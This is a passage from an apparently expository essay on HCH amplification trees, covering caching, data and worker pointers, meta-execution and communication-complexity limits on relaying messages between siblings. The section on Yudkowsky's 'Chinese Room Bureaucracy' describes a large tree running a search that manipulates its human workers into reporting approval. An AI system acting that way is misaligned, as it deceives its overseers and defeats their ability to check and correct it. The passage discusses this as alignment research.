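Caching, or reusing stored answers, avoids this recomputation. Ought leaves it out of its account of what a tree can do in theory, because caching only reduces the number of calls. Here it reduces them from 13,859 to 121, and for twenty steps from 93 million to 441. The store can still become huge, since the same bound allows about a trillion different questions for a machine that runs for a million steps.

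Storage also partly solves the problem of variation. If A has answered a question and the tree has stored the answer, B gets A's actual answer when it asks the same question, even if a fresh copy would have written something else. For this to work, B has to use exactly A's words, so the parent should paste A's question into B's instead of describing it. Ought mentions that software could learn to recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing, but then a false match would give B the answer to a different question.

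Fewer calls mean fewer chances for mistakes. If each worker independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake, 13,859 workers will all be right only 25% of the time, while 121 workers will all be right 99% of the time. But everyone who looks up a wrong stored answer gets the same wrong answer, so asking twice no longer reveals the mistake.

Caching doesn't reduce the depth. Each step back takes one level, so the ten-level tree from the discussion with Christiano, which has a depth of nine, could follow the machine for only eight steps. The wait is also long, because a worker asked about a distant cell must learn how the head moved before knowing which cell to ask about next. If each worker's own work takes one unit of time, ten steps without storage take 232 units, or 58 hours at 15 minutes per unit.

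### A matter of cost

Hubinger's result implies that, under certain limits, weak HCH can give the same answers as a tree in which siblings talk directly. Suppose every worker in that tree is deterministic, gets all its information in writing and does an amount of work at most polynomial in the length of the top question. Suppose the tree's depth is also at most polynomial in that length. The tree then has at most exponentially many workers, so one ordinary computer could imitate all of them, with all their messages, in exponential time. If the tree's final answer is a yes or a no, it has therefore solved a problem in EXP, and weak HCH has a strategy that gives the same answer. Weak HCH can produce longer answers one symbol at a time.

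So for these workers and this class of problems, the missing channel between siblings affects only how much computation the tree needs. That amount may be absurd, since the strategy can turn a tree of modest depth into one with exponentially many levels. If messages can contain pointers, Hubinger's result extends to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can settle.

It also requires someone to write down the linked tree as a program for the machine, including how its workers think. Nobody has such a program for a person, and if somebody did, the workers in the emulation would look up rules in a table without knowing what the whole computation was doing, much as Yudkowsky feared. Plain recomputation avoids this, because the worker who stands in for A reads A's question and thinks about it in the ordinary way. It is more likely to be useful, but it has no guarantee covering all of EXP.

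### Agreeing in advance

Siblings have less to recompute if they already agree on conventions. A rule that every distance is in kilometres settles the units for the whole tree, though every worker has to know that one line. A rule that every stored time ends in an offset would have prevented the failure in the appointments program.

Alignment researchers have described two ways to fix workers' behaviour in advance, mainly with safety in mind. In the first, a research team writes a lookup table of 100 million possible questions, which the team believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, the table gives the sub-questions to ask and some simple code to combine their answers. A search of this table then replaces the "human" in HCH. In the second, the team writes an overseer's manual on how to break up questions, hires someone to study and follow it, and monitors the quality of their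 work. The manual is in effect a compressed table, in the same way that a trained translator can put any ten-word English sentence into German, although nobody could list all the translations.

Either approach could settle many matters between siblings in advance. The team can make the entries for saving and reading a file use the same format. A table is also deterministic, so recomputing a sibling's answer always gives the right result, and a detailed manual at least makes workers more predictable. The manual can also define words, so their meaning changes less as questions pass down the tree.

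Copying workers saves time on such preparation. If a protocol for handing over code takes 40 hours to learn, a company with 10,000 programmers would spend 400,000 hours teaching it. In HCH, the original worker learns it once before being copied, so 40 hours is enough for a tree of any size. Defenders of HCH cite this as a reason to expect copies to coordinate better than human bureaucracies, which must train every new employee. Even some critics of decomposition accept this point, though they want people to test such protocols now, since so much may depend on them.

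The experiment with lists and dictionaries gives some idea of how much written agreement helps. When the two agents got full descriptions that named the data structures and included examples, their combined code passed 58% of the tests instead of 25%. Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications are the main means of coordination. But the single agent improved just as much, from 56% to 89%, so the gap between one agent and two stayed at about 30 percentage points. Much of the gain may have come from knowing better what the code was supposed to do. In another test, the two agents saw only the function names, and a third agent with the full description merged their code. The merged code passed 89% of the tests, but an agent that can rewrite both halves is close to being a single programmer. Still, the two agents were told to use clashing structures, and copies in HCH would start with no such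 disagreement.

A more basic objection is that conventions can remove what made HCH attractive. Part of the hope was that a system built from human judgement would cope with problems nobody had foreseen. With a lookup table, researchers have to notice and solve every important problem before the system runs. A manual preserves more of this flexibility, because the person following it can still spot a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant, whereas a table would fail unless it also included the misspelt version. But if each worker sees only a short question, they can't notice much.

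A worker with only good intentions and common sense may not be enough either. Defenders of the table and the manual doubt that a tree of such workers would stay safe as it grew, since nobody would have designed how its parts work together.

A table would have helped A and B with the time zone only if its writers had anticipated that problem. A manual could cover problems its writers never imagined by including a broader rule, for example that a worker who changes an agreed format must stop and report it. But A would still have to notice the ambiguity, and the parent would still have to carry the report to B.

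## Passing pointers to data and to workers

In the appointments program, the parent only has to carry one sentence from A to B. Suppose instead that A, with its children's help, writes a 50-page note on the history of clock changes in different countries, and B needs that note. In weak HCH, the parent has to receive the whole note in A's answer and then copy it into a question to B. At 500 words a page, the note is 25,000 words, or about 33,000 tokens, so the two copies take up about 67,000 tokens on the parent's page. In strong HCH, the parent can give B a label that points to the note instead.

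### One label for fifty pages

Ought introduces data pointers using the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to give to the first worker. In its notation, a worker puts square brackets around any part of a message that should be sent as a pointer. If a parent writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the child sees "What is #1 * #2?". The child can pass a pointer on without viewing its contents, for example by asking a child of its own whether #1 equals 1. It can also use the command "View #2" to see 5019.

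The text behind a label can contain more labels. Ought represents a book as a chain of messages, each containing one sentence and a pointer to the rest. A worker summarising the book can read a few sentences and pass the rest to a child. A contents page with one label per page would be better for A's note, because B could then open page 31 without going through the first thirty.

A can now answer its parent with "Stored times need an offset. Whoever writes the reading code should see [the note]." The parent sees a label in place of the note's text. It starts a new B and puts the label into B's question without opening the note, so the parent's page grows by only a few dozen words.

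Pointers save more tokens over longer distances. In the six-hop relay between distant workers, five intermediaries would have to read the note and write it out again without pointers, about 333,000 tokens in total. With pointers, each handles one line. The workers who return early to let the message through can also send shorter reports. A worker two levels above the bottom had to return 50,000 tokens of notes, but can now return one label for a list of ten labels, each of which stands for another list of ten.

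Labels also protect the wording, because no intermediary has any reason to shorten a label. Suppose, as before, that each of five intermediaries passes on what it should with probability 0.95. A label then arrives 77% of the time, the same as a single detail in a paraphrased message. But if B needs ten details, a label gives B all ten whenever it arrives, so B gets them all 77% of the time, compared with 8% when the details get lost independently.

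Forwarding a note unread also makes stored answers more useful. In Ought's example, a worker has to find the length of list #1. The worker asks whether the list is empty and, if it isn't, asks for the remainder of the list, then the remainder's length, and adds 1. These steps don't depend on what the list contains, so the system can store them once and reuse them for every list. A parent's decision to forward note #1 to whoever writes the reading code can be reused in the same way because it doesn't depend on what the note says. But this also means the parent hasn't checked whether the note makes sense.

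### What still takes time

The message still takes two hops and another round of delegation, and B still has to read the note. Reading 25,000 words at 240 words a minute takes 104 minutes, but a worker in Ought's scheme has 15. B could divide the note among ten children, who would each spend about ten minutes reading five pages and have less than five minutes to reply. This requires ten calls, one more round and another level of depth, and it works only if B knows what to ask. If page 4 contradicts page 46, different children read the two pages, and B learns of the contradiction only if both happen to mention the relevant lines.

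A parent who hasn't read the note must use A's covering sentence alone to decide which children need it. The parent could send the label to all of them in very few words, but each child would then have to take time to read the note or risk missing something important.

The text a label points to never changes. If a later copy of A corrects page 12, the corrected note gets a new label, and anyone who holds the old label still sees the old page 12. So B's material can't change while B is working, but B doesn't see the correction until the parent sends the new label.

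Ought wants text to be unchangeable, and siblings to have no direct links, so that each worker's goal stays clear. If A could rewrite the note in place, it would have to consider everyone who might hold the label and what each was doing with it. There is also no general rule for when to overwrite something. Every program with changeable data has its own conventions about who may alter what, and the workers would have to know them from the start. In contrast, they already have an everyday sense of what an accurate and helpful answer is. Pointers to things that change by themselves, such as a user in a conversation, need different rules.

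### Every decidable problem

Data pointers also extend what the tree can compute in theory. Ought notes that workers who can delegate and use pointers are computationally universal, meaning they can carry out any program. It suggests showing this by having the workers run an interpreter for the programming language Scheme, or by having each worker carry out one step of a universal Turing machine.

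In weak HCH, this step-by-step imitation needs the entire tape in every question. A question with pointers needs only the problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and two labels. Let L stand for the tape to the left of the head and R for the tape to the right, each as a chain that starts with the nearest cell. Suppose the rules tell the worker to write y and move right. The worker then does the following:

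1. It opens R and finds the first symbol, r, and a label R′ for the rest.
2. It makes a new left chain that starts with y and continues with L.
3. It gives a child the new state, the symbol r, the new left chain and R′.

A move to the left works the same way with the chains swapped. An empty chain means the tape is blank from there on. The worker looks at one new cell however long the tape is.

Ought suggests a doubly linked list, in which every cell points to both of its neighbours. This is awkward when text can't change, because replacing one cell means replacing its neighbours so that they point to the new version, then replacing their neighbours, and so on along the whole tape. Two one-way chains avoid this problem.

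Since the tape can now have any length, the workers can settle every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem for which some program always gives the right answer after finitely many steps. This class is larger than EXP, which weak HCH can reach without pointers. The result assumes that workers follow the strategy correctly, that the tree can have as many levels as the problem requires, and that nobody can tamper with pointers. If somebody could alter the text behind L, every later step might be wrong, and no worker would notice because none of them sees the whole tape. Tamper-proof pointers still don't protect against a worker who passes on the wrong label.

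In a simple chain, each step of the machine takes one level of depth. Pointers allow a much shallower arrangement because the machine's entire situation fits into a short answer, which a parent can get from one child and hand to the next. To run the machine for 1,000 steps, a worker asks ten children, one after another, to run it for 100 steps each. Each of them asks ten children to run it for ten steps, and so on. The ten-level tree from the discussion with Christiano, in which everyone may ask ten sub-questions, can run the machine for 10⁹ steps this way. The pointer-free strategy for EXP covers eight steps with the same depth. If the machine uses little tape, weak HCH can also use the shallow arrangement by writing the tape out.

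Each child needs the previous child's result, so the workers have to go one at a time. At one day each, they would still need about three million years.

### Workers with versions

A pointer can also refer to a worker. Ought calls this internal dialog and credits it to Christiano's earlier post "Strong HCH". In Ought's version, the command "Instantiate" returns @1, a pointer to a worker who has not yet received a message. Suppose a parent asks @1 for the size of a football field. The parent gets the answer, 4,351 square metres for American football, and @2, a pointer to the worker after that exchange. The parent then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?" and gets 7,140 square metres and @3.

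The second question makes sense only to a worker who remembers the first, so the parent has to send it to @2. But @1 still exists and still knows nothing about football. The parent can go back to any version as often as it likes and start a different conversation from there.

This removes much of the rereading in a relay, because the parent can send each new message to the latest version of the right sibling, who already knows the rest.

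The saving depends on being able to store a worker and resume it from the same point several times. This is possible with a program whose whole state is on a computer, but not with a person. For human workers, Ought instead gives the page to a new person. The worker pointer still saves the parent from assembling the record, but the new person has to read it.

With follow-up questions, a page no longer has just one question and one answer, so Ought lays it out as a running record of messages and actions. In its example, the page names the parent's page beside each question. If that name works as a pointer, a child who doesn't know which unit to use could ask the stored version of its parent without returning early. The parent itself would learn of this exchange only if the child reported it.

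### When two siblings write to the same worker

Suppose the parent of A and B starts a third worker, C, to look after the file format. It tells C the original format and receives @1, a pointer to C after that message. It gives @1 to both A and B and tells them to agree any changes with C. A writes to @1 that times need an offset. B writes to @1 that the title needs a vertical bar before it. If we number C's versions across the whole tree, this is what each version has heard:

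| Version of C | How it arises | Original format | Offset | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @1 | The parent explains the format | Yes | No | No |
| @2 | A writes to @1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| @3 | B writes to @1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| @4 | Someone who holds @2 passes on B's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A and B make their requests to different versions of C, and each version agrees without having heard the other request. A and B each believe they have settled the format with the worker in charge, but their code still doesn't fit together.

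Ought doesn't discuss two siblings who write to the same worker. The outcome is inferred from its rule that a message always creates a new version and never changes an existing one. Only A receives a pointer to @2, and the design has no mechanism for notifying B that @2 exists.

To share a conversation with C, the siblings have to take turns using the newest pointer. A writes to @1, receives @2 and returns it to the parent. The parent gives @2 to B, who writes to it and returns the next version. The pointer makes the same two hops as any other relayed message, and each turn takes a round. The parent can also let both siblings write to @1 at the same time, which splits the conversation, and then repair the split by sending B's request to @2. This takes an extra message, and C may then object that the two requests clash.

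A conversation between only two siblings can go much better, because the parent can give one of them a pointer to the other. In the appointments program, it could work like this:

1. The parent asks B for the reading code and receives the code and a pointer to B.
2. The parent asks A for the saving code and includes the pointer to B.
3. A notices the time zone problem and writes to B, who returns an adapted reader, a request for the bar and a newer pointer.
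4. A adds the bar, finishes its code, and returns both halves and the newest pointer to B.

This takes three calls and two rounds at the parent's level, compared with four calls and three rounds for the relay in weak HCH. If A had disliked the bar, it could have replied to B without involving the parent, and they could have continued for as long as their budget allowed. So strong HCH lets siblings talk without a relay. In this exchange, though, A consults B much as it would consult a child. B can raise an objection in its replies, but it can't contact A first, and it does no other work between A's messages. If another sibling writes to the original pointer to B in the meantime, it reaches a version of B that has never heard from A.

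In a similar example from Ought, a parent sends @1 the message "Let @2 and @3 debate question #1 and return a list of their arguments." The worker at @1 runs the debate, so the parent doesn't have to relay messages between @2 and @3. They can still answer each other only through the worker at @1.

Workers who can write to old versions of one another could also start endless loops. A might consult an old version of B, which consults an even older version of A, and so on. A budget that shrinks with every message prevents this. A worker with no budget left has to reply at once, even if only to say that it needs more.

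### Direct links or versions?

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes strong HCH more broadly, as including direct communication and a shared external memory. If the memory works like a whiteboard, it solves the sibling problem, because A can write "times need an offset" on the board and B will see it. If it works as Ought describes, A's writing creates a new version of the board, which B can't see until somebody gives B the pointer.

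Christiano endorsed the FAQ, which gives this account some weight, especially as he had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. But the meaning of "shared memory" could easily be one of the small points he would have put differently. Zhu compared the workers to ants in a colony and admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how the details would work. Ought's account is a better guide to what siblings can do, because it lists the commands and what each one returns. The two accounts are compatible if "shared memory" means a series of versions that workers pass around.

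A series of versions is enough for some of the uses Zhu has in mind, such as getting people who don't know calculus to design a rocket. One branch of the tree can develop calculus and return a label for its textbook, and the parent can give the label to the branch that works on engines. If two siblings extend the textbook at the same time, the parent can write a message containing both new labels without opening either text. This works well for lemmas and measurements, which can be kept together, but not for decisions. If one sibling chooses a vertical bar and the other a comma, somebody has to read both texts, notice the conflict and settle it.

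With worker pointers, a parent may also be tempted not to divide the task at all. It could give the whole appointments program to one worker and keep sending follow-up messages until the program is finished. A and B would then be the same worker, with nothing to relay. This is sensible when the job fits into one worker's context. As a general habit, it undermines the reason for building a tree, especially if the worker is an AI system more capable than the person asking. That person would then keep prompting a strong system without breaking the problem into pieces small enough to check. The parent could agree not to do this, but would have to give up some capability.

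### Turning a worker's state into data

Even with worker pointers, any state a human worker hasn't written down is lost when another person takes over. Meta-execution, which Christiano proposed and Ought also explains, avoids this by replacing the worker with a procedure that keeps its entire state in messages.

In meta-execution, each "worker" in the tree is itself a tree of real workers. When a worker would normally look at a page and decide what to do next, the system instead asks a second tree of workers, "What action should we take in context #1?" The label #1 points to the page, and the workers in the second tree open only small parts of it. In Ought's example, even a word appears as its first letter and a label for the rest. Together they choose an action, and the first tree carries it out.

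The system also has to turn the chosen action into something it can carry out. It can ask for the first character of the answer, then for the rest, and break these questions down further until each can be answered with yes or no. If the reply is neither, it asks again.

If the simulated worker needs a memory, the context includes its current state and the answer includes its next state. This satisfies the main condition for relaying a conversation in rounds, that the old notes contain everything that would affect a sibling's behaviour. Because the state of a simulated A is an ordinary message, the parent can store it, pass it on by label and resume A from it many times, even though the people doing the real work can't be stored.

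Each small decision now takes a tree of calls. If choosing one action takes 1,000 calls and a page records 40 actions, filling that page takes 40,000 calls. The simulated worker also can't have flashes of insight from seeing a page as a whole, because nobody sees the whole page, so it would be a poor substitute for a worker like Ramanujan. It can hold a conversation only because all of its state is written down.

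Ought mentions a possible safety advantage. If reading a text would make a human worker malfunction, the tree may be able to avoid this by analysing the text piece by piece. A parent who forwards a label without opening the text is similarly protected, but B isn't if it then opens the full text.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that none of the one-day workers with their phone numbers would have the global picture. A parent who forwards 50 pages unread is a mild example of what worries him. He called such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a term Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

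The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces good Chinese replies without understanding any of them. Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand what the person inside doesn't. He therefore warns that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside has no influence on which dish it orders.

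The same could happen to the workers' good intentions. Yudkowsky argues that if kind and honest people carry out the steps of a Turing machine, their kindness doesn't pass to the program it runs. Letting them write a different symbol when they see fit wouldn't help, because they don't know what any symbol is for. A person's values can guide only what that person understands, so the values of the people in the tree may not guide something that is understood only by the tree as a whole. He adds that a large enough tree could end up running a search for whatever makes the workers report approval, and that a search much smarter than the workers would probably find ways to manipulate them.

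Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system is safe whenever its parts are. In his view, bad aims come from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well by some measure. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful process like this, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding one, and then repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search, which would put the project back where it started.

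The objection is weak for the appointments program. The parent doesn't understand the note on time zones, but A wrote it and B reads the parts that matter, so the workers who make the decisions know what they are deciding. When data is forwarded by label, only the workers in between don't understand it. Yudkowsky's concern is much stronger when the workers run a Turing machine to settle a decidable problem, because each of them sees only a state, a symbol and two labels, and could be helping with almost anything.

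Christiano's plan needs a way to notice a harmful search when no worker can see all of it. Ought's reflection command is one candidate, since workers could ask their children about the record of the computation, for example whether any part of the tree explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities. But workers would only find searches that somebody thought to look for. Ought also suggests that understanding a huge computation through many small questions may be as hard as the other problems the tree can't yet solve, so reflection might require the ability it is meant to help the tree gain.

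### Pointers for language models

An ordinary variable can serve as a data pointer for a language model. In the recursive language models of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), a variable in a programming environment holds the long input outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and can pass slices of it to further model calls, which return their answers to the code.

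The variable's name serves the same purpose as #1, and printing a slice corresponds to "View". If the code splits A's note into ten slices and sends each to a separate call, the ten calls are siblings, and none receives the others' answers. However, the code can insert one call's answer into the next call's question without displaying it to the model that wrote the code. This is the same unread forwarding as in strong HCH, with the same limits. The second call can't start until the first has finished, and the model answering the second call still has to read what it receives.

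Code can overwrite ordinary variables, but not Ought's pointers. If two calls return revised versions of the same note and the code saves both under one name, the later version replaces the earlier one. Ought's design would keep both versions under separate labels, and a worker who held both could compare them.

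## Exchanges too large or too interactive for the parent

Pointers let a parent forward a text without reading it. Whether that is enough depends on how much the workers have to tell each other and how often they must wait for replies. In the earlier tree with ten children per parent and 1,000 bottom workers, each child of the top worker heads a branch with 100 bottom workers. About nine out of ten random pairs of bottom workers are in different branches and connected only through the top worker, so its context is likely to fill up first.

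### Totals and votes

Suppose the 1,000 bottom workers vote on whether the appointments file should have a bar, a comma or a tab before the title. Each parent adds up its children's votes and reports three counts. If each report takes ten tokens, the top worker reads 100 tokens from its ten children. It would still read 100 if more levels brought the tree to a million bottom workers.

The parents do have to report the counts, because if they report only the winner, a minority can decide the vote. In a vote between a bar and a comma, the comma needs six of the ten votes to win a group, six of the ten groups to win a branch, and six of the ten branches to win the whole tree, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 votes out of 1,000 are enough.

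This kind of merging works whenever a parent can compute the summary for its whole subtree from its children's summaries. Totals and maximums can be merged, and so can averages if each report includes both the sum and the number of workers. Medians can't, because the median of the groups' medians is usually not the median of all the numbers. If the numbers are whole numbers up to a million, the top worker can still find the median by asking how many workers have a number below 500,000, then repeating the process on the half of the range that contains the median. This takes about 20 rounds of very short messages.

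*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies to such summaries the limit behind Wentworth's theorem, that information can't grow as workers pass it on. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. The three counts leave out who voted for what but lose nothing about the result, so for the vote the two sides are equal. For a summary such as "the file format is settled", they aren't. The paper uses the inequality to argue that a single agent with the full context can do at least as well as agents who pass messages. That is little help when C is too long for any one worker, which is the usual reason for building a tree.

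### A notice to everyone, a letter to each

Suppose each bottom worker writes one part of a very large program and has a 100-token notice that all the others need. A parent just above the bottom collects 1,000 tokens of notices, a branch head collects 10,000 and the top worker collects 100,000. To send the notices back down, the top worker has to copy all of them into each of its ten questions, which adds another million tokens, unless it has pointers and can send each child a label instead.

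But every bottom worker still has to read the other 999 notices, or 99,900 tokens, which takes more than five hours at the reading speed assumed earlier. Direct links wouldn't shorten that. The top worker reads no more than anyone else, so if this exchange is too large for the tree, it is also too large for a team whose members can all talk to each other. Both would have to cut the notices down. In the tree, the parents can do that as they pass the notices up, by removing duplicates or dropping what seems unimportant, though somebody may need what they drop.

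Far more tokens reach the top if each worker has a separate 100-token message for every other worker, perhaps because each part of the program calls every other part in its own way. Each bottom worker still receives 99,900 tokens. But each of the 1,000 workers now has 900 messages for other branches, so the top receives 900,000 messages, or 90 million tokens. Reading them would take a person about 195 days without sleep.

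Data pointers reduce this figure. Each bottom worker can sort its messages into one list per branch, and divide each list by group. For each of the other branches, a parent then makes a new list of its ten children's labels, without opening the lists they refer to. Each branch head passes nine labels up, so the top worker receives 90 labels and hands each one to the right child. If a label takes five tokens, that is 450 tokens instead of 90 million.

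The work moves to the recipients, who have to find their own messages inside the lists. A bottom worker opens 1,899 lists to find its 900 messages from other branches: 9 lists of groups, 90 lists of senders, 900 lists that divide a sender's messages by group, and 900 lists of individual messages. Each list holds ten labels, so together they take about 95,000 tokens. Messages from the worker's own branch add about 5,000 more.

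| Exchange among 1,000 bottom workers | Each bottom worker reads | The top worker reads |
|---|---|---|
| A vote with three options | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
| One notice from each worker to all | 99,900 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| A separate message for every ordered pair | 99,900 tokens | 90,000,000 tokens |
| The same, with data pointers | about 200,000 tokens | 450 tokens |

So a large number of messages need not be a problem for strong HCH, at least if nobody has to reply. If someone does, the whole tree has to go through another round.

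### Adding cross-links to a hierarchy

Few real tasks require a message for every pair. In most organisations, people contact whoever they need, and nobody can predict who that will be. Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) simulated this kind of traffic in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*. They pointed out that economists who recommend pure hierarchies often assume a task that splits into independent parts, such as adding up a set of integers. They studied what happens when a task doesn't split this way, and how much a few extra links would help.

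Their model starts with a pure hierarchy and adds links at random. The chance of a link between nodes i and j is proportional to

e^(−D/λ) × e^(−x/ζ), with x = √(dᵢ² + dⱼ² − 2)

Here D is the depth of the two nodes' lowest common superior, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of levels from that superior down to each node. Two siblings have x = 0, while two nodes that share a grandparent but not a parent have x = √6. When λ is small, the links are mostly near the top of the hierarchy, and when ζ is small, they are mostly between nodes with a small x.

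At each time step, every node sends μ messages on average. Another setting determines how far the messages go, from immediate colleagues only to anyone. A node passes each message it receives to the neighbour closest to the target in the hierarchy. It knows which of its subunits contains the target, but not where in that subunit the target is. If neither the node nor a linked neighbour is above the target, the node passes the message up.

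Dodds and colleagues measured congestion by ρᵢ, the probability that node i handles any given message. In a network of N nodes, node i handles μNρᵢ messages per step and fails if that exceeds its capacity. The table gives the largest organisation that avoids failure when messages can go to anyone and no node can handle more than 570 per step.

| Type of network | Where the extra links go | Largest size |
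|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 1,600 |
| Local team | Between siblings, at every level | 1,800 |
| Random interdivisional | Between different main branches | 2,400 |
| Core-periphery | Among the nodes nearest the top | 5,500 |
| Multiscale | At every level, but most densely near the top | 9,300 |

Multiscale networks also needed few extra links. A hierarchy of about 3,900 nodes has some 7.6 million possible pairs, but adding about 3,900 links brought nearly all the improvement. With random, local-team or interdivisional links, it took about ten times as many before congestion fell. As multiscale networks grew, the busiest node's share of the messages fell roughly as N^(−0.28). In a network ten times as large, that share was roughly half, but the busiest node still had about five times as many messages to handle because the total was ten times as large.

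Core-periphery networks could do as well or slightly better, but a small change in λ or ζ could turn one of the best networks into one of the worst. When all messages stayed among close colleagues, the type of network made no difference.

The local-team network adds the links between siblings that HCH lacks. It did badly because most siblings are far from the busy part of the hierarchy. With six subordinates per node and 9,331 nodes, there are more than 23,000 pairs of siblings, and only 15 are directly below the top. Links between siblings at every level would still reduce the top worker's load. In the tree with 90 million tokens at the top, messages between branches could go directly from one branch head to another. Each branch head would handle 9 million tokens going out and 9 million coming in, so the heaviest load would fall from 90 million to 18 million, which is still far too much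 for anyone to read.

The simulation models only message traffic. Its messages have no length or content, intermediaries never garble them, and no node solves any problem, so we can't learn from it whether a tree with cross-links would give better answers. Its nodes also stay in place from one step to the next, unlike workers in weak HCH. Dodds and colleagues expected real firms to resemble multiscale networks, but they didn't test any firms. Anyone adding cross-links to HCH would also have to address Ought's worry that workers who can reach distant parts of the tree no longer have a simple goal.

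### Two lists and one common name

The workers in the exchanges so far know what they want to send, but workers often don't. Suppose siblings A and B have each listed 10,000 names from an archive, and the parent wants to know whether any name is on both lists. There may be only one such name, but neither sibling knows which it is.

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies such problems. Two people each hold half of the input and want to answer a question about the whole. The theory counts only the bits they exchange and allows them unlimited computation. A lower bound on those bits therefore holds however clever the siblings are, and since all their messages go through the parent, the parent must relay at least that many bits.

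The two-list problem is called set disjointness. *The Story of Set Disjointness* (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, 2010) gives a short proof that solving it requires a lot of communication between deterministic workers. Suppose all the names come from a register of n people, and B's list contains exactly the names missing from A's. There are 2ⁿ such cases, one for each possible list for A, and in all of them the right answer is that no name is on both lists.

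Suppose two of these cases lead to exactly the same conversation. In one, A has list x and B has the remaining names, y. In the other, A has x′ and B has y′. Each sibling reacts only to its own list and the messages so far, so the conversation would also be the same if A had x′ and B had y, or if A had x and B had y′. Since x and x′ differ, one of them contains a name that the other lacks. If that name is in x′ but not in x, it must be in y, so x′ and y share it. If it is in x but not in x′, it must be in y′, so x and y′ share it. Either way, the siblings give the wrong answer in one of the swapped cases.

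They therefore need a different conversation for each of the 2ⁿ cases, and at least one more for lists that do share a name. With n bits they can have only 2ⁿ different conversations, so they need at least n + 1 bits. They can achieve this minimum if A sends one bit for each person in the register and B then announces the answer with one more bit.

Random choices don't help much. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved that the siblings still need a number of bits proportional to n, even if they may be wrong a third of the time, and Razborov later simplified the proof. For lists of k names, when k is less than half of the register by some margin, the number of bits is at least proportional to k. Sampling a few names won't work, because in Razborov's hard cases the lists share exactly one name a quarter of the time and none otherwise.

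Håstad and Wigderson (2007), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness*, showed that a cost proportional to k is also enough, however large the register is. Their method needs a shared supply of random numbers, which the parent could put in both questions:

1. A and B use the numbers to make the same long series of random subsets of the register, tossing a coin for each name.
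2. A finds the first subset that contains every name on its list and sends its position in the series.
3. B crosses out all its names that are not in that subset, since A can't have them. If the lists have nothing in common, about half of B's names go.
4. They continue with the shorter lists, and whoever has fewer names looks for the next subset.

If a list barely shrinks, the siblings conclude that they have a name in common. A random subset contains all k of A's names with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so A usually has to look through about 2ᵏ subsets to find one that does, and writing that subset's number takes about k bits. Later messages get shorter as the lists do, and the total stays proportional to k.

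No real worker can use this method with 10,000 names, because A would have to search about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets. In practice, A can instead use a rule that both siblings know to turn each name into a 40-bit number, and send the numbers. This takes 400,000 bits, and the chance of any false match between different names is about 1 in 11,000.

The lower bound is modest when converted to tokens, and the theorem leaves its constant of proportionality open. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 10,000 bits fit into about 600 tokens, and the 40-bit numbers into about 23,500. A parent with a large context could therefore relay the search for two lists of this length. But the theorem rules out any method whose messages stay short as the lists grow, the way three counts stay short for any number of voters.

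Pointers again let the parent pass on A's list without reading it, but B or one of B's children must then read the list, or as much information about it as the same bound requires.

### One round too few

Other exchanges need very few bits but many rounds. Suppose A and B, with their subtrees, each manage an archive of a million files. Each file refers to exactly one file in the other archive. The parent wants to start at file 1 in A's archive, follow ten references, and learn whether the last file's number is odd or even.

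In the obvious method, A reports the first reference, B the second, A the third, and so on for ten rounds. Each reference is a number up to a million and takes 20 bits, so the whole exchange takes 200 bits.

Computer scientists call this pointer jumping or pointer chasing. The "pointers" are the references in the files, not the labels in strong HCH. In *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, Nisan and Wigderson (1993) showed that the amount of communication needed can rise exponentially if the two sides have one round fewer than they need. The exact bounds depend on whether the siblings may use random choices, and they are weaker than the jump from a few labels to almost the whole input that people sometimes describe.

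Let n be the number of files in each archive and k the number of references to follow. With k rounds and A speaking first, the siblings need about k log n bits. Nisan and Wigderson also proved that with k − 1 rounds, deterministic siblings need a number of bits at least proportional to n − k log n. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a very short proof of a lower bound of n/8 bits when the wrong sibling speaks first. This bound also applies when a round is missing, since B could open with a meaningless bit. With a million files and ten references, the siblings would then need at least about 125,000 bits instead of about 200.

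The siblings can nearly reach this bound. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, mention a simple trick that saves the last round. B adds one bit to its first message for each of its million files, showing whether the reference in that file is odd or even. When A reports the ninth reference, the parent can look up the answer. The exchange now takes nine rounds and 1,000,180 bits, or about 59,000 tokens on the parent's page. If a round takes 15 minutes, the trick saves 15 minutes. The total is about 5,000 times the earlier 200 bits, but only about a twentieth of the 20 million bits that B's references take up.

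Random choices reduce the number of bits siblings need to exchange for long chains. Mao and colleagues describe a method by Nisan and Wigderson in which the siblings first choose 10n/k positions at random and send each other the references at those positions. They then follow the chain as usual and can skip a round as soon as it reaches one of the chosen positions. For a chain of k = 1,000 references in archives of n = 1,000,000 files, they choose 10,000 positions and exchange 400,000 bits, in addition to about 20,000 for the chain itself. If the chain never visits the same file twice, the chance that it misses all the chosen positions is less than 1 in 20,000. In general, the number of bits needed is at most proportional to (n/k + k) log n, and Mao and colleagues proved that it is at least proportional to n/k + k.

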